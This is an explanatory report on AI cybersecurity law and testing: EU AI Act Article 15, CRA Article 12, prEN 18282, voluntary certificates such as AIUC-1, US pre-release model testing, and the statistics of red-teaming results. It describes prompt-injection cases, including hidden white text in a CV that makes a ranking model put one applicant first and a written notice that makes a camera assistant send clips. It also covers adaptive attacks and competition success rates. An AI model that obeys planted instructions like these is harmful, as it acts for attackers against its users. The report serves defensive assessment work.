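The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) largely leaves makers to identify possible attacks on a trained model themselves. The EU's AI Act names several such attacks, but its cybersecurity requirement applies only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of those systems are also connected products under the CRA, so the CRA has an article on how the two laws apply together.

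### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists five AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (the misleading inputs used in evasion attacks), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", which it does not explain.

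The Act does not name prompt injection in its list of AI-specific attacks. However, its general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs should cover prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a document can do this.

Makers must take measures against the listed problems "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article sets no pass mark, such as a limit on how many manipulated images a model may misread or a minimum time testers must spend trying to fool it. Makers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they do not have to publish a comparable figure for its resistance to attack. A single threshold would hardly suit both a recruitment program and a medical device. But without one, an authority has to argue what was appropriate before it can show that a maker broke the rule.

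*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that robustness concerns accidental causes of failure and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. For example, a detection model might miss people wearing a certain patterned jacket. This is a robustness problem if the wearer just happens to own the jacket and a cybersecurity problem if a burglar bought it to fool the model, although the weakness in the model is the same in both cases.

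Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly develops defences for models. A maker may therefore be able to meet part of the cybersecurity requirement with ordinary software around the model, such as a step that requires a person to approve risky actions.

### Which products are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of their intended use. Commentators often call these stand-alone systems. The listed uses include biometric identification, emotion recognition, recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

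Other AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts or toys, or are such products themselves. This applies only if the product requires a third-party assessment.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 narrowed this second group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that an AI function is not a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

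Most AI-enabled consumer products therefore fall outside the high-risk class, including televisions that recommend films, speakers that answer questions and office programs that draft replies. The robot lawn mower is a special case because the amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements could cover a model that stops the blades when a child comes near.

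The home camera is probably not high-risk either. Its recognition model detects that a person is in view but does not identify anyone. Its wifi brings it under the radio equipment rules, which are among the safety laws that can make a product high-risk, and those rules require a notified body to assess it if the owner can skip setting a password. But under the amendment, an outside assessment does not count if the product needs it solely because of risks other than health and safety. If an update let the camera identify visitors by their faces or guess their moods, the maker would have to check Annex III again.

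### Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), as copied on cyberresilienceact.eu, allows a high-risk AI system that the CRA also covers to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the CRA. The first paragraph of Article 12 sets three conditions. The product must meet the CRA's security requirements, the maker's processes must meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the CRA declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker must still show accuracy and robustness separately.

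The 2026 amendment added the same rule to the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the laws interact. The rule does not help makers of AI-enabled medical devices, because the CRA excludes those devices. It also does not help a company whose recruitment service runs only in a browser and is not part of any product the CRA covers.

Under the second paragraph, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies. For a recruitment program that employers install on their own computers, this procedure is internal control, in which the maker itself assesses whether the program meets both the AI Act's requirements and the CRA's. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body may also check the CRA requirements if the authorities have confirmed that it meets the CRA's conditions for assessors.

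Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI follow the assessment procedure in that product's safety law. Some of these laws let makers avoid using a notified body, an outside assessor, if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a maker may use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The AI cybersecurity standard is still a draft, so a toy maker, for example, could not yet avoid a notified body by following standards alone.

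The third paragraph makes an exception for products that the CRA classifies as important or critical. If the AI Act would let the maker use internal control but the CRA requires an outside assessment, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA's requirements. Without this exception, a maker could avoid assessment by a notified body by adding a high-risk AI function to such a product. For class I products, the exception applies only when the maker has not fully applied suitable standards or an equivalent.

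The fourth paragraph lets makers of these products join AI regulatory sandboxes, in which they develop and test a system under an authority's supervision.

### A smart-meter gateway with two assessments

The maker of a smart-meter gateway might add a model that predicts dangerous overloads and disconnects equipment to prevent a fire. The model would be a safety component in the supply of electricity, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The AI Act lets the maker assess its own system for that use. The maker examines the system's training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and signs a declaration that the system complies.

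A smart-meter gateway is also a critical product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a notified body must assess its cybersecurity unless the Commission makes a European certificate compulsory. The assessors might examine how the gateway stores its keys, checks updates and separates the household's network from the grid operator's.

It is less clear who checks whether false meter readings could make the model miss an overload. Under the exception, the notified body assesses only the CRA's own requirements. These include a general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks, which gives the body a reason to ask about such readings, but the maker writes the declaration that is supposed to demonstrate compliance with Article 15. A careful notified body would probably want to see the evidence for that declaration. Another might consider the model part of the maker's self-assessment.

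The division of work looks quite different for other products:

| Product | Who assesses the AI requirements | Who assesses cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Installed recruitment program, default CRA class | The maker | The maker |
| Smart-meter gateway with overload model | The maker | A notified body under the CRA, or a certification body |
| Insulin pump with an AI dosing function | A notified body under the medical device rules | The same body; the CRA does not apply |
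| Home camera | Nobody, because it is not high-risk | The maker or a notified body under the CRA |

### A compliant product with a vulnerable model

A product can meet the CRA's general requirements and still be open to an attack on its model. For example, the installed recruitment program, which uses a language model to rank applicants, encrypts its files, accepts only signed updates and has no component with a published flaw. An applicant adds a line of invisible white text to a CV that instructs the model to put this candidate first. The model follows the instruction, although nobody has broken in, stolen a password or altered any code.

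As with the camera's assistant, an assessor might call this a known exploitable vulnerability. The maker could argue that the attack achieves little because a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. But the recruiter never sees the CVs of better candidates whom the manipulated CV pushed off the shortlist.

Article 12's third condition is meant to close this gap. A declaration that covered only encryption and updates would not demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, so the presumption should not apply. The CRA's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, also say that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. If the product is self-assessed, however, its maker decides whether the condition has been met.

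A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also count towards compliance with Article 15, but only for the requirements it covers, as Nolte and colleagues note. A certificate like the one for Hikvision's cameras, which excludes the detection functions from the evaluation, would be little evidence that the model resists attacks.

A maker can fully comply with Article 15 and still sell a system that someone later fools, because the law requires only appropriate protection.

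### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

The first new date falls nine days before the CRA applies in full, so the maker of the recruitment program has to prepare for both laws at once. A maker of connected toys will have to comply with the CRA nearly eight months before Article 15 applies to any high-risk AI in them.

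Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### The draft standard, prEN 18282

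*prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, should give Article 15 its technical detail. It covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional matters such as network protection to other standards.

A maker that follows the draft first describes the system's circumstances and what needs protecting, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each problem named in Article 15, the maker selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15 leaves out, including hidden prompt injection as in the CV example.

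The chapter on testing covers red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential data. Its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set pass marks for particular types of product. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the maker may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

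Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts, report that recent classifications of attacks on AI agents came too late to be used in the drafting. They also stress that makers should use software outside the language model to enforce limits on an agent's actions.

Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments on the draft from 15 May to 15 July. CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on 12 January 2027 and lists the standard as not harmonised, so the Commission would still have to cite it.

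To save time, the standards organisations have agreed to skip the final vote on six delayed AI standards, apparently including this one, if the national bodies approve the draft at the comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations would then address comments from that stage in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

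The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman, the watchdog for EU institutions, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. The complaint matters more here than for most standards because Article 15 leaves the committees so much to decide.

### A self-certified emotion recogniser

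Some developers have tried assessing a high-risk system without waiting for the standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) examines software that reads facial expressions for an art installation, where a film changes with the viewer's mood. The paper uses the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

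The team assessed only reliability and fairness. Its rebuilt version of the original model chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that random guessing would give. The existing documentation reported accuracy and had not revealed this problem. The researchers then enlarged the network, added training images and labelled them by age, gender and race to compare groups.

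The new model reached 68% accuracy on test images, above the minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. If that figure is an average over all the test images, the model's confidence is now higher than its accuracy justifies. Its accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The team accepted this partly because older people were not the installation's main audience, and concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects.

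This result has no legal effect. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so meeting it creates no presumption of conformity. The researchers did not carry out the AI Act's assessment procedure, which ends in an EU declaration of conformity and requires, among other things, a quality management system. The result also provides no evidence of resistance to attack, because the team left out safety and security.

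Self-assessment might not be available for this system. For biometric uses such as emotion recognition, the AI Act allows self-assessment ("internal control") only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system once the rules apply.

### What applies to the home camera

If the camera is not high-risk, Article 15 does not apply, and the AI Act does not require its maker to test the recognition model against misleading images or the assistant against planted instructions. Any obligation to protect the models has to come from the general wording of the radio equipment rules and the CRA.

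The AI Act does impose transparency duties on the assistant, but they don't make it harder to trick into sharing a clip. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and providers must generally mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The law firm COBALT points out that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the postponement. Systems already on sale before August had until 2 December to add the marking.

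The maker could still use prEN 18282, which can also apply to systems that are not high-risk. Its list of attacks would help fill the gap that Koutidis and colleagues found in conventional threat-listing methods, and the maker could include the test results in the CRA technical file. Following the standard would not give the camera a presumption of conformity under the CRA, even after the Commission cites the standard for the AI Act.

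## Voluntary AI certificates and government testing of models before release

The home camera's maker may want to reassure customers about its AI assistant even where the law does not require a test, and several organisations sell certificates for this. But an "AI certificate" may cover the company, one of its products or the trained model inside the product.

| Object | Example | What a good result shows about the home camera |
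|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The maker has procedures for finding and handling AI risks |
| A particular AI product | AIUC-1 certificate | The assistant, as configured for the test, withstood a set of attacks |
| The underlying model | US government testing before release | Very little, because the tests measure what the language model could help an attacker do elsewhere |

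### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to develop or run AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, then assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

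Auditors read the policies and risk assessments, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. At the camera company, they might ask who approves a new recognition model and then look for the record of the last approval. They might also read a penetration-test report, mainly to confirm that the company does the testing its procedures require, but they do not attack the camera themselves.

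The company could therefore follow its procedures, decide that planted instructions are an acceptable risk, and keep its certificate while selling an assistant that obeys any written instruction held up to its camera. A small competitor with almost no paperwork might sell a safer one. The certificate is better evidence of how a company will handle problems over several years, which matters to a business customer that depends on a supplier's frequently changing AI.

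ISO writes the standard with IEC and does not certify anyone. Commercial firms do the audits, and certificates normally last three years, with a check at least once a year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for the competence and impartiality of these firms, and accreditation bodies can check that the firms follow them. The standards bodies earn money by selling copies of the standard. Companies pay the firms that audit them, which gives those firms a reason to keep their customers happy.

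### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The government intended from the start to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI issued a technical specification that April and adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, in December.

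ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles as the UK code, grouped into five phases from design to disposal. Each principle has detailed provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Several of the requirements would improve the home camera. Its maker would have to give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risks of those permissions. That should prompt the maker to ask whether the assistant needs to send clips without the owner's approval. The maker would also have to run its own evaluations of the language model it buys, even if the model's developer had already tested it.

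Another requirement is that developers disclose threats they cannot resolve. For example, if the language model's developer cannot eliminate prompt injection, it must tell the camera's maker, which must then tell the camera's owners.

The provisions on testing are less strict. Developers must test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, and companies must test a system before deploying it. But ETSI only recommends using independent testers and repeating the security tests after a major update. It sets no pass mark and lets companies weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. The standard also acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after companies apply controls.

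A company that claims to follow EN 304 223 may be the only one to have checked that it does. ETSI has planned a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development. Unless the European Commission cites EN 304 223, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act.

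Neither the UK government nor ETSI sells certificates for the standard. However, ETSI depends on membership fees, and its members include technology companies that would have to meet its requirements. The companies' engineers know what is feasible, but the companies benefit if the requirements are cheap to meet.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society.

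Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first that AIUC authorised.

1. The company chooses which agent to certify. AIUC reviews its policies, technical documents and safeguards, and identifies what is missing.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe actions. It also tests for invented answers and harmful output.
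4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. These checks are much more frequent than the three-year renewals common among product labels, which suits agents whose models and tools keep changing. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, but many are variants of the same attack, such as one planted instruction in several languages. Mindgard sells tools for this kind of testing, so it gains if more companies seek the certificate. Mindgard also notes that AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test.

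For the home camera, testers under the scheme could check whether the assistant shares clips when it reads a planted instruction. They would need to include instructions shown to the camera as well as typed ones. The maker could also submit a version of the assistant that only answers questions, leaving clip sharing outside the certificate. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive points out that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers.

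A company can satisfy some AIUC-1 controls with documents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one that lets a company either implement guardrails against misuse or document them. For this reason, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society controls. Zeltser also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

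### Who profits from an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps applicants prepare for the tests. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

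AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. Mindgard reports that a licensed insurer carries that risk, which weakens this argument. AIUC earns commission on the policies, part of which may depend on how low the losses are, so a run of bad claims would still hurt it, though less than the insurer. It also earns commission on each new policy immediately, whereas a lax test might take years to produce a loss.

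AIUC launched with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the models behind many agents. The auditors also compete for the applicants' business. Schellman sells audits for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 and recommends the two as complementary. BSI, a British certification company, advertises the same service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That makes the audit more independent, but AIUC still runs the attacks that much of the evidence depends on.

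The test results can be accurate despite these conflicts. An agent that faces thousands of test attacks every quarter has probably had more scrutiny than one whose maker only filled in a questionnaire. The scheme would be more convincing if an accredited laboratory with no financial stake in the insurance ran the attacks.

### The CAISI agreements

Governments have concentrated on the models themselves. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar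 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The tests focus on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards. Testers can then measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which matters because a criminal may later find a way around the refusals.

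CAISI has no power to stop a release. Developers take part voluntarily, and a completed evaluation does not certify that the model is safe.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* added a second, partly secret process. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

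Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, can use the model to strengthen their defences early. The order does not set a waiting period between partner access and public release.

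The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. If the NSA concluded that a model was dangerously good at hacking, the order would not give it the power to block the release, though other laws might. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that such a model would be a strong candidate for export controls, and that the president can demand some information from companies on national security grounds.

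Wilson Sonsini also reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days of access. A month is long enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result, especially if the developer keeps changing the model. The order also creates difficulties for developers, because it sets no deadline for the government's answer, commits the government to sharing assessments only "as appropriate", and leaves little scope to challenge a designation.

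### What the government has published

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement.

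Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It also excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This exclusion is odd for security, because a developer cannot recall copies of an open model, whereas it can withdraw access to a closed one.

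In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The same month, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce key documents. The public can read the order and the announcements of the CAISI agreements, but not the framework itself, the threshold for a covered model or the list of trusted partners.

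The test tasks should stay secret because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn from them. The government could still disclose who qualifies as a trusted partner and how a developer can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside review to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, though the government would keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

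### Proposals to make the tests binding

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of some advanced models it judged unsafe. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let them challenge a blocked release in federal court, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these details from a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks.

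Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts, but who would run the tests was still in dispute. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and their progress since then is unclear. A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying advanced models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

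The main argument for compulsory tests is that developers can decline voluntary ones when testing matters most. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release, depends on developers' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Compulsory testing would also keep careful developers from falling weeks behind rivals that skip it.

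Opponents worry about delay and about giving officials control over which models the public can use. The June order itself rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. Delay can also harm security, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software. An American ban would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a model with similar abilities.

The present secrecy would be a much bigger problem under a binding law. A company can accept an unexplained result if it remains free to release its model. If the government could block the release, a court would need to know the threshold and how the model exceeded it. Congress could keep the test tasks classified but require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an assessor separate from the agency that decides.

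### Dangerous capability and product security

Even if the government's tests were binding, passing them would not show that a product is secure. They mostly measure how much a model could help its user harm others, which is how *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework. Product certification, by contrast, tests whether an outsider could turn the product against its user.

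Two invented versions of the home camera's assistant show how the results can diverge:

| Version of the assistant | Test of the model's hacking ability | Test of the camera with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model with little technical skill, able to send clips without approval | Well below the threshold | Fails, because a written notice makes it send a clip to a stranger |
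| A frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws, in an app that requires the owner to approve every transfer | Above the threshold, so it becomes a covered frontier model | Passes, because the notice can only trigger a request that the owner refuses |

The small model causes a security failure just by reading a sentence and acting on it, which requires no knowledge of hacking. Government testers normally would not see the camera or its approval step, because they examine the model before anyone builds it into this product.

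The two types of test also call for different versions of the system. Testers measuring dangerous capabilities may want the safeguards reduced to see the most the model can do. Someone certifying the camera should test it with its safeguards on and its permissions set as customers will receive them.

Government testing of models can cover security risks that matter for products. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it also tested whether agents built on them would follow planted instructions. The result can help a company choose a model, but the company would still have to test its own product.

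A model's capabilities also affect how much damage a compromised product can do. If the camera's assistant could run code on the home network, an attacker who took control of a frontier model might use it to hack the owner's computer and other devices. The small model would probably be much less useful for that. A maker that switches to a more capable model therefore has reason to review the assistant's permissions, even if the new model is better at ignoring planted instructions.

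## What a security test can show about an AI component

When a laboratory checks whether the home camera rejects firmware without the maker's valid signature, the answer is yes or no, and it holds for as long as that version of the code is in use. The code could still contain a mistake that the tester missed, but repeating the check will not change the result.

To test the camera's AI assistant, testers can show the camera a hundred written instructions to share a clip and count how often the assistant follows them. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an instruction that fails once may work the next time. Nobody can yet work out from a large model's numerical values which other wordings would succeed. The test therefore produces a rate that applies only to the kinds of instruction the testers chose.

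### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is p ≈ 3/n. For 300 attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

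Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. An assistant with this weakness would still have a 22% chance of getting through the 300-attempt test without a failure.

For a camera model with a million users, these rates give the following numbers of cameras that would share at least one clip:

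| Success rate and attempts per attacked camera | If attackers target every camera | If they target one camera in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, one attempt | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.5%, one attempt | 5,000 | 5 |
| 0.5%, 100 attempts | About 394,000 | About 394 |

The number of incidents depends as much on how often people attack the cameras as on the assistant, and a laboratory cannot measure the frequency of attacks before sale. If every camera were attacked once, the success rate would have to be 0.001% or lower for the maker to expect no more than ten incidents. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

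### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. If the 300 attempts are 30 rewordings each of ten basic attacks, they may amount to little more than ten independent tests. With ten clean tests, the upper bound is about 26%.

An attacker can also buy the camera, try notices with different instructions at home, and use only the one that works best. That notice might succeed 60% of the time even if the average success rate in the laboratory was 0.5%. Because every camera uses the same language model, the notice may work on most of them, so many incidents could occur at once after months without any.

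The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, measured this effect in January 2025. The tests, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. In each simulated task, the agent encountered a harmful instruction in data while working on a legitimate request. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model using some of the simulated office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging tasks.

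The institute also tested repeated attempts at five harmful actions, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. With p at 57%, the formula for repeated attempts gives almost 100%. The real figure was lower because some actions were much harder to trigger than others, and repetition helps little when the agent almost never performs an action. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the effect of repetition when p is an average over attacks with different success rates. CAISI recommends looking at each action separately, because sending a harmless email matters less than running a malicious program. For the home camera, a laboratory would need separate rates for sharing clips and for changing alert settings.

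### A public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, later ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated web pages. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this.

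Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

These percentages depend partly on how people played. The total includes exploratory attempts that participants never submitted for judging, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Participants could also see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The participants' extra information supports that view, but people with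 more time or better tools could have succeeded more often.

Comparisons between models may be more useful than the attack success rates themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply and that more capable ones were not consistently safer. A company that chose a weak model could not protect it by hiding which model it used, because attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

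Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a newer contest that tests agents in the form companies deploy.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Developers publish similar results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a direct test of how much a result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the newer version longer and on more varied attacks.

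| Model, with extended reasoning on | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detection filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Someone who saw only the older attacker's results would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker. Filters that inspect incoming material for planted instructions cut the success rate against Opus 5 by about four-fifths. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

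The model's name does not fully identify what Gray Swan tested either. When a request looks like hacking, another safety filter sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in Fable 5.1's stronger test came through that model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without a failure. The 3/n rule would put the attack success rate below about 0.1%, but Gray Swan trains its attacker on earlier Claude models, so the bound would not hold for someone who practised on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's July card had reported a rate of 0.56% for Opus 5 against the older attacker, compared with 2.68% in September, probably mostly because the September tests included answers from Opus 4.8.

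Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is less reassuring for a consumer product, because anyone can buy the home camera and study it. The maker might still detect a customer who shows its cloud service hundreds of suspicious notices.

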